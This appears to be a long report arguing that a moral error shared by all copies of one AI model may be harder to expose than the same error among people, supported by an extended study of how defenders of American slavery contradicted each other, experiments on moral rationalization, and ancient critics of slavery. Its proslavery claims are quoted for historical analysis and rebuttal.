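# Many human justifications and one AI justification: which moral errors are easier to expose?

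## The argument and the terms it uses

A moral error is a mistaken judgment about what is right or permitted that a person, society or AI system sincerely holds. Societies have kept up such errors for centuries, and the people who defended them gave many different reasons. AI systems now give moral advice and act on moral judgments, and those judgments could also be wrong. But a popular system runs as many copies at once, and all of them may defend an error in the same way. The argument that this would make the error harder to notice has five steps.

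Suppose a country wrongly jails people who cannot pay their debts. If a thousand of its citizens were asked to defend the practice, some would say that debtors are hiding money and that prison makes them produce it. Others would say that debtors are irresponsible, will never have any money, and are better off with a roof over their heads. A few would quote scripture or say that their grandfathers did the same. The first two answers cannot both be true of the same debtor, so someone who hears both has reason to wonder whether either one explains why the country has debtors' prisons. Some citizens would refuse to defend the prisons because they think them wrong.

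Suppose one AI model receives the same request in a thousand separate sessions and always answers that lenders would stop lending to the poor without the threat of prison, so prison is necessary for the poor to be able to borrow at all. The answer is consistent both internally and across sessions, so a listener would find no contradictions among the defenses. None of the answers includes an objection to the prisons.

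Written out, the argument is this:

1. People who defend a moral error give divergent reasons for it, and some of those reasons contradict each other.
2. Some people always reject the error.
3. Contradiction among the defenders, and dissent from the people who reject the error, help to expose it.
4. Copies of one AI model share a single coherent justification, and no copy dissents.
5. So an error in the model's values is harder to expose than the same error among people.

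The conclusion is about how easy moral errors are to expose, not how often they occur. A model might make far fewer moral errors than people do, and those errors could still be harder to find. The argument also doesn't need words as strong as "always" in step 2 and "no copy" in step 4. Much of the contrast would remain if dissent were only common among people and rare among copies.

### What copies of a model share, and where they differ

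An AI language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly gives the model text to continue or tasks to do, and adjusts the weights to improve the results. When training ends, the developer loads copies of the weights onto many machines, so every conversation with that model uses the same weights.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes a model, meaning its architecture and weights, from its physical and virtual instances. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model at a given time, and a virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation. Hardware is a poor basis for counting copies because one conversation can pass between servers in different states and one chip can process many conversations at once. A copy in step 4 is therefore a virtual instance. In *What We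 Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly says that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. However, he would still count a conversation as one entity if the service switched to a different model halfway through, whereas the copies in step 4 have to share their weights.

During a session, the model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. So two copies with identical weights can differ in the text they were given and in which tokens were drawn. The text a copy is given includes the deploying company's instructions, the user's messages, and any stored memories of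 earlier work.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, creating seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. They ask whether the result is one agent, because all eighteen start out identical, or eighteen agents, because each has its own task and memory. Such swarms already exist. Arbel and colleagues cite the developer of Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. On their account, an agent's goals come partly from training, which all the copies share, and partly from prompts and accumulated memories, which may differ between copies. A cluster of copies may therefore end up with identical goals, competing goals, or a mixture.

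It is still natural to expect copies of a model to agree. A model's moral verdict on debtors' prisons, for example, depends heavily on its weights, which every copy shares. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents built on one model "may literally use the same module for making decisions", which casts doubt on game theorists' usual assumption that separate agents make separate decisions. A thousand sessions of one model are more like one person answering the same question a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than like a thousand people answering it once.

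However, sharing weights does not alone guarantee the same answer, as the El Farol problem, a standard puzzle about crowding, shows. Suppose a hundred agents must each decide whether to visit a bar with sixty seats. If each goes with a probability of 60% and makes its own random draw, attendance will usually fall between fifty and seventy. The agents all follow the same policy, but knowing one agent's choice does not help predict another's. If instead every agent reasons that the bar was full last week and should be avoided, all hundred stay at home. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) distinguishes a shared random policy, which is harmless as long as the draws are independent, from similar reasoning about a shared history, which makes the agents' choices correlated.

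Whether a model's sessions agree on a moral question depends on how lopsided its probabilities are. A model that rejected debtors' prisons in half of its sessions would seem as divided as a split electorate. If it rejected them in 1% of sessions, a thousand sessions would contain about ten rejections on average, and the chance of there being none would be roughly one in 23,000. For a thousand sessions to be 99% likely to contain no rejections, the chance of rejection would have to fall to about one in 100,000 per session. (These figures assume that every session gets the same prompt and that the draws are independent.) Step 4, read literally, therefore requires the model's answer to be nearly certain in each session, not just very likely.

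Real sessions also differ in their prompts. Beckmann and Butlin note that some prompts radically change a model's behaviour. Smaller differences can matter too. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the moral wording of a dilemma shifted models' judgments, and the shifts differed between languages. A user who asks in one language whether a debtor "betrayed" a lender may get a different answer from one who asks in another language whether prison "harms" the debtor's children.

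### Verdicts, reasons and dissent

Both halves of the comparison concern uniformity, which can apply to verdicts or to reasons. A verdict is a moral conclusion, such as the claim that debtors' prisons are permissible. A reason is the argument someone offers for a verdict. Two speakers, Ann and Ben, can agree on the verdict, the reason, both, or neither.

| | Same reason | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
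| Same verdict | Ann and Ben both accept the prisons, because lenders would otherwise refuse the poor. | Ann accepts the prisons because debtors hide money. Ben accepts them because debtors have no money and need shelter. |
| Different verdicts | Ann and Ben both want the poor to be able to borrow. Ann accepts the prisons because they reassure lenders. Ben rejects them because they frighten borrowers. | Ann accepts the prisons because debtors hide money. Ben rejects them because nobody should lose their freedom over a debt. |

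Ann and Ben, who reach different verdicts for the "same reason", share a premise but not a whole argument, because they disagree about what the prisons do. Step 1 describes defenders who give the same verdict for different reasons, and Step 4 describes copies that give the same verdict for the same reason.

People commonly agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it, and this is often welcome. In law, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people who settle on a result, and perhaps on a narrow explanation of it, without settling on any fundamental principle. Sunstein thought such agreements were an important source of social stability and a way for diverse people to show one another respect. The political philosopher John Rawls hoped for something similar on a larger scale, which he called an overlapping consensus. For example, Catholics might support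 Rawls's principles of justice on grounds of natural law, while secular humanists support the same or similar principles for their own reasons (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004).

Reasons can also differ without contradicting each other. If one defender of debtors' prisons quotes scripture and another cites his grandfather, both could be right about the facts they appeal to, whereas the defenders who disagree about whether debtors have money can't both be right. Step 1 includes both kinds of difference, but one may be more useful than the other to someone trying to find out whether the practice is wrong.

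A dissenter is someone inside the group who rejects the verdict. A citizen who thinks the argument about lenders is nonsense but accepts the prisons because of scripture is not a dissenter, however fiercely she attacks the other defenders. A defender of the practice cannot be a dissenter, so the group in step 2 has to be the whole society that has the practice, including the imprisoned debtors. Among copies of a model, a dissenter is a session that rejects the verdict the other sessions give. A session that gives the usual verdict for an unusual reason adds to the variety of reasons but does not dissent.

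### Rationalization

The reasons people give for a verdict may have little to do with how they reached it. A rationalization is a justification found for a verdict already reached on other grounds, and the person who gives it may be sincere.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) illustrate the idea in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* with Dana, who buys a newspaper and receives a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and wants to keep the money. She tells herself that the seller is a fool who shouldn't be selling newspapers if he can't count, that she has been overpaying because a couple of last week's papers were wet, and that nearly everyone keeps extra change. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen another customer keep the $20.

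Schwitzgebel and Ellis use a stricter definition than the one above. They say rationalization requires a distorting factor, which draws the thinker towards a conclusion without being good evidence for it and then biases her search for justifications. In Dana's case the factor is her wish to keep the money, which none of her justifications mentions. Their first test is whether she would have stayed about as confident without those justifications, by finding others or by giving up on justifying herself. The second is whether she would have found them too weak if she had not wanted the money. Meeting both tests suggests rationalization, but Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat them as symptoms and not as a definition. A habitual rationalizer can still sometimes find a good argument.

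Schwitzgebel proposed a looser account in a 2015 blog post, *a theory of rationalization*, while the two were still working on the paper. On that account, someone rationalizes if they believe a claim, try to justify it, come to accept some justification as the rational grounds of the belief, and hold the belief from causes very different from those grounds. This account is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require a hidden wish. If training had fixed a model's verdict on debtors' prisons, and the argument about lenders played no part in producing that verdict, the argument would be a rationalization in this broad sense. The five steps don't depend on whether a model literally believes its verdicts, which is a separate dispute.

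A person can also make a moral error without rationalizing, by reasoning carefully from a false premise, and a rationalizer can reach the right verdict by luck. Rationalization may explain step 1 of the argument: if people don't hold a verdict because of the reasons they give, different people can give whichever reason comes to mind most easily.

### Exposing an error, persuading its defenders and ending the practice

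To expose an error is to give observers good grounds to recognise it as one. These observers might be fellow citizens, foreigners or later generations or, for an AI model, its developers, outside testers or ordinary users. In the debtors' prison example, a listener who notices that the defenders contradict each other about whether debtors have money has some grounds for doubt, even if no defender changes their mind.

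Persuading the defenders is a further step, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test suggests why it can fail. A rationalizer who loses one justification looks for another and keeps the verdict. If someone shows Dana that last week's papers were dry, she can still fall back on the seller's foolishness and everyone else's bad habits. An observer may learn a good deal from watching her switch justifications, even if she learns nothing.

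Ending the practice is also different from recognizing that it is unjust. A legislature might close the debtors' prisons because they cost too much, even if every citizen still believed they were just. It might also keep them open for decades after most people had recognized that they were unjust, because lenders controlled enough votes.

These three things separate in an unusual way when the defender is an AI model. A user may persuade the model in one session, so that it ends by condemning the prisons, but this doesn't change the weights, and the next session starts where the first one did. Developers can retrain or withdraw the model without persuading it in any session. They need grounds for thinking that its verdict is wrong, though, and the argument's conclusion is that those grounds would be harder to find.

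### How the steps can be tested

Step 1 is a claim about people. The report tests it next, using the defence of slavery as the main historical case, along with experiments on how people justify what they already believe. Step 2 then requires looking for dissenters in societies that practised grave wrongs. What those dissenters achieved is relevant to the part of step 3 about dissent. The part about contradiction is a problem in the logic of testimony, which concerns how much a listener can infer about the truth when witnesses agree and when they conflict.

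This report first tests step 4 with studies of whether copies of a language model give the same moral reasons. It next covers whether training may make a model's moral arguments more consistent without making them more correct. If so, training could produce a coherent defence of an error, as step 5 requires. The report then returns to step 4 with studies of whether copies, or different models, can supply dissent. Last, it tests step 5's assumption that nothing about a uniform justification makes up for the missing contradiction and dissent. This assumption needs testing because critics can study at leisure an argument that every copy repeats, and they need to refute it only once.

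## How people defend a moral error with reasons that contradict each other

Slavery in the American South is a good test of step 1 because its defenders left a large written record. Daly, in the encyclopedia article *Proslavery Writing*, dates the surge in their publications to 1831, when William Lloyd Garrison founded an abolitionist newspaper, the *Liberator*, and Nat Turner led a slave revolt. Over the next thirty years, ministers, economists, physicians and novelists published defences of slavery. White Southerners who thought slaveholding immoral could rarely answer them in public, because their neighbours drove such people out of the region. The defenders could argue freely with each other about why slavery was right, and did so at length.

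### Ministers against polygenists

Religious defences of slavery sold the most copies. Ministers pointed out that Abraham held slaves, that Leviticus let the Israelites keep foreigners as permanent slaves, that Jesus never condemned slavery, and that Paul sent a runaway slave back to his master.

James Henley Thornwell, a Presbyterian and the South's leading theologian, preached a version of this argument in Charleston in May 1850, at the opening of a church for Black worshippers. His sermon, *The Rights and the Duties of Masters*, takes its text from one of Paul's letters, which tells masters to give their servants "that which is just and equal". Thornwell thought it obvious that by "servants" Paul meant slaves. He argued that the church had no grounds for expelling slaveholders now, since Paul had accepted them as fellow Christians. But he also insisted that the enslaved man was "of one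 blood with ourselves", had sinned as his master had, and had an equal stake in redemption.

Other defenders, the polygenists, denied that common blood and held that God had created the human races separately. *Josiah C. Nott, George R. Gliddon, Louis Agassiz*, on the website Theories of Race, reprints extracts from their best-known American advocate, the Alabama physician Josiah Nott. In lectures from 1844, Nott proposed that there is "a Genus, Man, comprising two or more species". He compared Black and white people to the horse and the ass, and used another scientist's skull measurements to argue that Black people had smaller brains. *Types of Mankind*, which he published with George Gliddon in 1854, brought the theory to a wide public and had gone through nine editions by 1900.

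| Question | Ministers such as Thornwell | Polygenists such as Nott |
|---|---|---|
| Do all people share the same first ancestors? | Yes, everyone descends from Adam and Eve. | No, God created the races separately. |
| Does Genesis describe the origin of all people? | Yes. | No, Moses gave the ancestry of the white race only. |
| Do enslaved people have the same moral nature as their masters? | Yes, they can sin and be saved in the same way. | No, the races differ permanently in morals and intellect. |

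On each of these questions at least one side had to be wrong. The two justifications for slavery are easier to combine, since someone could believe both that the Bible permits slavery and that slaves are inferior. They clashed because the polygenists, according to *‘The offspring of infidelity’* (Luse, 2008), claimed that *only* permanent inferiority could justify bondage. The ministers also defended slavery as paternalism, a relationship in which the master cares for his slaves and answers to God for them. This ideal required master and slave to share a common humanity, which the polygenists denied. Shortly before the Civil War, Thornwell warned that anyone who defended slavery by denying common descent was "aiming a fatal blow at the institution".

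Luse also found that the ministers used many of the same arguments and sources against polygenism as the abolitionists did. The ministers pointed out that complexion, hair and facial features vary gradually from one race to another, so nobody could say where one supposed species ended and the next began. Some denied that there was a uniform "Negro type". A reader who distrusted abolitionists could therefore find part of the abolitionist case in the work of ministers who approved of slavery.

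This put the ministers in an awkward position. John Bachman, a Lutheran pastor and naturalist in Charleston, wrote a book defending the unity of the human species. He owned slaves and didn't question white superiority, yet he complained that people who shared his view of human unity had been "stigmatized as abolitionists and the enemies of the South" (quoted in Bolar, 2014, *There's Power in the Blood*). Politicians had their own reasons for preferring the other side. According to Nott, Secretary of State John C. Calhoun drew on polygenist science in 1844 while negotiating with Britain and France over the annexation of Texas.

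Some defenders of slavery tried to remove the contradiction. The physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that Genesis describes two creations, with Black people made alongside the animals and white people descended from Adam. A slaveholder could then accept both the Bible and the claim that the races were separate species, but he would have to give up the common descent that Thornwell thought Christianity required.

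Neither theory of human origins settled whether slavery was right. Bachman believed in one human species and kept his slaves. Louis Agassiz, a Swiss naturalist who contributed an essay to *Types of Mankind*, believed the races were created separately and, according to Theories of Race, supported political equality for Black people. Even Nott wrote in 1854 that "no race has a right to enslave or oppress the weaker", before warning against hasty changes to existing institutions. Even if his biology had been correct, he would still have needed a moral argument for slavery, and he had already conceded the main premise of the argument against it.

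### Markets and masters

People who defended slavery on economic grounds also disagreed about whether it belonged to the free market or protected people from it. Thomas Dew, a Virginia economist, argued in 1832 that market forces had naturally produced slavery and that governments should therefore leave it alone. But George Fitzhugh argued in the 1850s that a slave society was better than a capitalist one. He said that the whole philosophy of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* came down to an old saying, "Every man for himself, and Devil take the hindmost".

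These two defences can't both be right about markets. Dew held that the forces that produced slavery also made societies prosper, while Fitzhugh held that those forces ruined the weak and that slavery was valuable because it restrained them. The defences also lead to different predictions about whether slavery would last. Most ministers and economists took something like Dew's side and readily admitted that slavery would, or even should, eventually disappear. Daly contrasts them with a smaller group who defended slavery as a permanent relationship between superiors and dependants.

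Thornwell belonged to the smaller group, as did many of the South's biologists. He therefore agreed with many polygenists that slavery should last, but disagreed with them about whether slaves were his kin. Many of his fellow evangelicals shared his view of human origins but expected slavery to end. Defenders of slavery could agree on one premise and disagree on another, so they did not divide neatly into two camps.

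They also disagreed about what kind of thing slavery was. *When Slavery Was Called Freedom* (Daly, 2002) reports that by the 1850s evangelical ministers were arguing that the South had a free economy and that slavery was a form of free labour. Fitzhugh, the politician James Henry Hammond and the sociologist Henry Hughes instead defended slavery as a general system of labour and a proper basis for social order. A minister who accepted their view would have had to stop calling slavery free labour. A polygenist would have had a different difficulty, because a general system of labour doesn't obviously require the workers to be a separate species.

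A smaller conflict was over whether slavery was profitable. William Harper, a South Carolina judge, wrote that slave labour could never be as cheap as free labour. Hammond consoled slaveholders with the thought that "what is lost to us, is gained to humanity". *A Southern Stewardship* (Faust, 1979) quotes both men to show how defenders presented slavery as a moral duty and not as a source of profit. Their view fits poorly with Dew's account, since it is hard to see why market forces would produce a system that costs employers more. It also fits poorly with the view of many ministers that the cotton boom was a sign that God was rewarding slaveholders.

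### How opponents used the conflicts

Abraham Lincoln attacked the reasons people gave for slavery one at a time. His *Notes Regarding Slavery* fill a single handwritten page, which editors date to July 1854 without firm evidence. He first asks why, if A can prove that he may enslave B, B can't "snatch the same argument" and prove that he may enslave A. He then tries three answers.

1. *Colour.* A is white and B is black. The rule must then be that lighter people may enslave darker people, which makes the defender a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin than his own.
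2. *Intellect.* The defender says he didn't mean colour exactly, but that whites are intellectually superior. By that rule he is a slave to the first man he meets who is cleverer than he is.
3. *Interest.* The defender says that he may enslave another man if he can make it his interest. Then the other man may enslave him on the same terms.

The first two answers fail because colour and intellect come in degrees, so almost everyone has less of the relevant quality than somebody else. The third fails because anyone can have an interest in another person's labour. Lincoln uses a single imaginary opponent, who gives up one reason and moves to the next without ever doubting the conclusion.

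A polygenist could have answered the first two steps of Lincoln's argument by saying that slavery depended on species, which has no degrees. A man with slightly darker skin than his neighbour would still belong to the master's species. But the proslavery ministers had already attacked that answer with their evidence that the races shade into each other. Someone who accepted both Lincoln's argument and theirs would have had few racial grounds left for defending slavery.

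The argument in the note doesn't apply to the ministers' own defence, which rests on God's permission and not on any quality of the slave. Lincoln addressed that defence in other private notes, *Fragment of Notes on Pro-slavery Theology*, which editors place between May 1857 and October 1858. He imagines Frederick Ross, a clergyman whose book was called *Slavery Ordained of God*, deciding whether God wants a particular man to remain a slave. The Bible gives no indisputable answer, and nobody asks the man himself. So Ross decides, while sitting in the shade with gloves on and eating bread that the man is earning in the sun. If Ross decides the man should be free, Ross will have to go out and work for his own bread.

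Lincoln is criticizing the judge here. Ross's wish to stay in the shade is a distorting factor in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's sense, like Dana's wish to keep the $20. That wish gives an observer a reason to check Ross's reading of the Bible carefully, but it doesn't show that he has misread it.

Some defenders of slavery denied that slaves were human, but Frederick Douglass, a leading abolitionist speaker who had escaped from slavery, pointed out that their own laws contradicted this. In *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July*, a speech from 1852, he declined to argue that slaves were human because slaveholders had already conceded it. He said Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a Black man could be put to death, and only two of them carried the same penalty for a white man. A state that punishes someone for a crime treats him as a responsible being. Southern states also heavily punished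 anyone who taught slaves to read or write. No one passes such laws about "the beasts of the field", because animals can't learn to read.

The argument works best against defenders who denied that slaves were fully human. Two years later, in *The Claims of the Negro, Ethnologically Considered*, Douglass described a respectable Richmond journal that rested its entire defence of slavery on that denial. Theories of Race's *Frederick Douglass* notes that he gave the address soon after *Types of Mankind* appeared. The journal's defence fails if Virginia's statutes were right about what slaves were capable of. Thornwell had also said publicly that slaves shared their masters' moral, religious and intellectual nature.

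Thornwell could have accepted everything Douglass said about the statutes. A polygenist might also have replied that slaves could learn to read and were still inferior. So the reading laws exposed one false premise but did not refute other defences. The conflicts were still useful to opponents, who could cite the ministers as evidence against separate species and the slave states' own laws as evidence against the claim that slaves were like animals. This does not show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

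### Keeping the verdict and changing the reason

Nott's work on mixed-race families shows how a defender can lose a supporting claim and keep the theory. If Black and white people were separate species, their children ought to be hybrids, like mules. In the 1840s Nott maintained that people of mixed race had the shortest lives of any group and that those who married each other had fewer children. He later saw many long-lived mixed-race people in Mobile, New Orleans and Pensacola, and couples among them with large families. He kept his theory of separate species by deciding that the white people of the Gulf Coast, many of them of French, Spanish or Italian descent, were a darker type whose blood mixed more successfully with that of Black people. This adjustment protected a claim that had failed its test, though scientists are sometimes right to adjust a theory when they meet surprising evidence.

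A larger change came after the Civil War. During the war, southern Christians had tried and failed to bring slavery up to what they called Bible standards by legalising slave marriages and letting slaves read the Bible. Luse reports that after the Confederacy lost, many white Christians took up polygenism, the theory their ministers had condemned as an attack on the Bible, and used it against racial equality and Reconstruction, the postwar attempt to rebuild the South and give freed people civil rights.

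After 1865, the verdict being defended changed slightly, from slavery to white supremacy. While slavery lasted, the ministers had needed the idea of a common humanity to explain the master's duties to his slaves. Once it ended, they no longer had to explain those duties, and the claim that the races were created separately was a convenient argument against giving Black people the vote.

In his 1867 pamphlet *The Negro*, the clergyman Buckner Payne, writing as "Ariel", used scripture to support the new reason. He argued that Black people were beasts who did not descend from Adam and Eve and had no souls. Thornwell had also appealed to the Bible when he called the slave his brother.

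Not everyone accepted the change. Seabrook's *Arial Refuted*, a reply to Payne, came out in Charleston the same year. Other clergy kept both the old verdict and the old reason. According to Genovese's *An Uncertain Trumpet*, southern clergymen conceded after the defeat that God had punished the South for treating its slaves unjustly, but maintained that upholding slavery was not in itself a sin. What a population says may also change because different people speak up, so the shift can't show how many individuals swapped one reason for another. It does show that the verdict could outlast the argument that had been its main public defense.

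### Experiments on how people justify their verdicts

Psychologists can test whether different arguments change people's verdicts on less serious questions, but historians can't rerun the 1850s to do the same.

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), in *Moral Dumbfounding*, interviewed 30 university students about several stories, including one about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who have sex while on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and never do it again. Most of the students said that it was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the detail in the story that ruled it out. Students often dropped one reason and looked for another, and some eventually said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but were still sure that it was, a state the paper calls moral dumbfounding. Lincoln's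 imaginary defender of slavery similarly moves from colour to intellect to interest, but the students sometimes admitted that they had run out of reasons.

The study was small, and Haidt and colleagues never published it in a journal. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) raised a more serious objection in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm. Someone who still expects harm has a reason for the verdict, even if the interviewer won't accept it. After allowing for such reasons, Royzman and colleagues counted only one of 53 participants as dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, found dumbfounding more often. In their interviews, people admitted to having no reason in 17% of cases and just repeated that the act was wrong in another 9%. The effect probably exists but is less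 common than the original study suggested.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a Swedish experiment that tested whether people would defend moral opinions they didn't hold. On a paper form, 160 people rated their agreement with twelve moral statements. One version of the form included the statement that governments ought to forbid (or permit) large-scale surveillance of email as a way to fight crime and terrorism. While a participant turned the pages, a patch of glue on the clipboard pulled away a slip of paper and uncovered altered versions of two statements. "Forbid" might now read "permit", but the participant's rating stayed the same. The experimenter then asked the participant to read some of the statements aloud and explain the ratings.

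Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally marked in at least one case. The psychologists call this choice blindness. Someone who had just marked surveillance as wrong could explain fluently why it was right, and that explanation can't have produced the original answer. Marking a form in a park is not much of a commitment, though, and a slaveholder who had defended slavery for twenty years would have noticed if someone had reversed his answers. But the experiment shows that a person can produce a sincere and sensible argument for a verdict within seconds of being told that it is theirs.

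People adopt and abandon general principles almost as easily. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked people whether it was acceptable to kill one man to save a larger number. In one version the man was called Chip Ellsworth III, a name meant to suggest he was white, and his death would save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. In the other he was called Tyrone Payton, a name meant to suggest he was Black, and his death would save members of the New York Philharmonic. Politically liberal participants were more willing to endorse consequentialism, the view that the best overall outcome decides what is right, when the victim was Chip. More conservative participants showed no such difference. In another of the five studies, conservatives were more accepting of a military attack that unintentionally killed civilians when the civilians were Iraqi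 than when they were American, and liberals showed no significant difference.

Uhlmann and colleagues also gave some participants both the Chip and Tyrone cases in turn. Liberals still judged the first case according to the victim's apparent race, but then gave the second case the same verdict. Those who first said Chip's death was acceptable because it saved more lives said the same of Tyrone's. Someone questioning one of these participants would therefore have heard the same principle applied to both men. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared people who had started with different cases. This is the most useful experimental result for step 1 because it shows that people who share a bias can contradict one another while each remains consistent.

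The three experiments support the suggestion that rationalization lies behind step 1, though participants didn't have to defend anything as grave as slavery. A Presbyterian minister and an Alabama physician who had each first decided that slavery was right would have had different reasons readily available.

### How far the reasons cluster

The defenders of slavery drew on a limited set of reasons. Faust found that their essays usually followed a standard form. The writers began with the Bible, went on to the history of slaveholding civilisations, argued that nature had made people unequal, and described the master as a steward whom God had entrusted with the care of lesser men. E. N. Elliott, who edited a large proslavery anthology in 1860, boasted that all the defenders stood "on, substantially, the same ground". The defenders saw this consistency as one of the main strengths of their case.

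Part of the explanation is that these defenders of slavery knew each other. Dew was a close friend of the novelist Nathaniel Beverley Tucker, Tucker wrote regularly to Hammond, and Hammond was close to Nott. Faust charted the connections. The writers had read the same moral philosophy at college, as educated men in the North had, and they corrected each other's drafts and manners. They kept their distance from people who broke the pattern. The scholar George Frederick Holmes thought that Fitzhugh's reckless style made his work "incendiary and dangerous". Faust regards Fitzhugh as marginal to the movement, though later historians have given him more attention than almost any other defender.

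Faust even fits Nott into the common pattern, since Nott described all science as a revelation from God. Luse, by contrast, treats the dispute over polygenism as a major public controversy that ran through sermons, lectures and newspaper editorials. They differ partly because Faust worked mainly from the tracts and letters of a small circle of intellectuals, who had good reasons to appear united, while Luse looked for the most popular sources he could find. Both accounts can also be true. Thornwell and Nott agreed that white people should rule and that God had arranged it, but contradicted each other about whether God had created one human species or several. Daly notes that other proslavery writers were troubled by Nott's rejection of the Bible but not by his belief in white supremacy, because racist assumptions lay behind every form of the defence of slavery.

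People's reasons also fall into a few types in present-day disputes. In *Rationalizing Meat Consumption*, Piazza and colleagues (2015) asked people why it is acceptable to eat meat and sorted their answers into four categories: natural, normal, necessary and nice. These covered between 83% and 91% of the answers, and necessity was the most common. People disagree about whether eating meat is a moral error, but the study shows how they defend a common practice, whether or not it is wrong.

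The variety an observer finds depends partly on how broad the categories are. The category "necessary" includes both the claim that humans can't be healthy without meat and the claim that they can't get enough protein from anything else. One could similarly sort most defences of slavery into biblical, racial, economic and paternalist types, but "biblical" would then cover both Thornwell, who thought Black people descended from Adam, and Payne, who thought they didn't.

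The meat study is a bigger problem for step 1, for a different reason. Eating meat could be natural, normal, necessary and nice all at once, whereas a listener in Charleston in 1850 would have had to decide whether Thornwell or Nott was wrong about Adam. Step 1 is therefore too strong if it means that the defenders of every moral error contradict each other, because some widely shared practices have several popular defences that are consistent with each other.

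## Whether moral errors always had dissenters, and what the dissenters achieved

Step 2 of the argument is that some people always reject a moral error. The American South fits this claim easily, because its defenders of slavery were answering abolitionists who ran newspapers and gave speeches. Ancient slavery is harder to fit, because Greeks and Romans owned slaves for well over a thousand years, and hardly anyone whose writing survives thought this was wrong.

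### Ancient critics of slavery

The best evidence that some people in classical Greece objected to slavery comes from Aristotle, who disagreed with them. In *The Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, he reports that some people thought a master's rule over slaves was contrary to nature. In their view only law made one man a slave and another free, so slavery was unjust. He doesn't name these critics or say how many there were. He also mentions jurists who objected more narrowly to the custom that prisoners of war belong to the victors. They detested the idea that greater strength could give one man a right to own another.

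Aristotle replied that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow reason but did not have it themselves, so they were better off with a master. But he conceded that his opponents were partly right. He wrote that people's natures often do not match their positions, and that some actual slaves are not slaves by nature. A Greek who accepted this should have concluded that Athens held some of its slaves unjustly, but Aristotle offered no way to identify them.

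One Greek critic we can name is the orator Alcidamas, who wrote a speech supporting the Messenians, whom Sparta had ruled as serfs until Thebes freed them around 369 BC. In the best known of its three short surviving fragments, he declares that God left everyone free and that nature has made nobody a slave. Taken literally, this rejects all slavery, but he was arguing for the freedom of one Greek people from another, and nobody knows whether he would have applied the principle to a foreign slave in the Athenian silver mines.

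*Did Abolitionism Exist in Ancient Greece and Rome?*, a survey of the sources on the blog Tales of Times Forgotten, finds no organised movement against slavery in either civilisation. Later writers who felt uneasy about slavery mostly accepted it. The Roman philosopher Seneca reminded a friend that slaves came from the same stock as their masters, but denied that he wanted to free them. Augustine thought God had not originally meant men to rule other men, but he considered slavery a just consequence of sin. Neither was a dissenter in the sense of step 2, because both thought a good man could own slaves.

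Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, attacked slaveholding in a sermon on Ecclesiastes, probably between 375 and 380, while discussing a verse in which the speaker boasts of buying slaves. Pearse (2019), in *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery*, reprints the passage in English. Gregory argues that God made human beings in his own image and gave them authority over animals only, so a man who owns another man claims a power that even God does not use. He then asks what such a being could cost: "How many obols did you reckon the equivalent of the likeness of God?" He reasons that because God gave the whole earth to humankind, anyone who buys a person would have to be buying the earth as well. Finally, he says that the masters' proof of ownership is a piece of paper that worms could eat, and that masters have the same guts as their slaves and will turn into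 the same dust.

Scholars disagree about what Gregory was trying to do. Huffmaster (2019), in *Slavery as a Foil*, points out that Gregory neither calls for abolition nor orders his listeners to free their slaves, and that he goes on to condemn gold, usury and wine in the same sermon. Two other commentators think the master's vanity bothered Gregory more than the injustice to the slave. Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, reply that this reading underplays what he says about freedom. The dispute hardly matters for step 2, because Gregory held that nobody may own another person, whatever his motive for saying so.

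Gregory's sermon had very little effect. His brother Basil, also a bishop, owned slaves and thought slavery was good for them. Members of the family do seem to have freed slaves when they took up a religious life. But Huffmaster quotes the historian Peter Garnsey, who judged the sermon unique in the surviving evidence, which is substantial and shows church leaders accepting slavery. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed the historian Christopher Brown, people in many societies questioned slavery, but nobody kept up a successful moral campaign against it until the British abolitionists of the eighteenth century, about 1,400 years after Gregory preached.

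The historian Robert Fogel, whom the Sentience Institute quotes, wrote that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years". Aristotle's opponents and Gregory show that this is an exaggeration, but a small one, since most Romans could have lived their whole lives without hearing anyone condemn slavery outright.

### Whether the enslaved were dissenters

The written record leaves out most of the people who had the strongest reason to object. A slave who thought slavery was wrong was a dissenter, because slaves were members of the societies that held them, just as the imprisoned debtors in the earlier example were members of their country.

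The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks slaves expressed their dissent through their actions. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she says that with every act of resistance, slaves were in effect declaring, "I don't accept this regime." American slaves broke tools, walked off plantations without a pass, and killed and roasted their masters' pigs. They also escaped to the North in a steady stream, while no free workers went south to ask to be enslaved. Anderson treats this as powerful evidence against a popular defence of slavery, that slaves lived better than northern wage workers.

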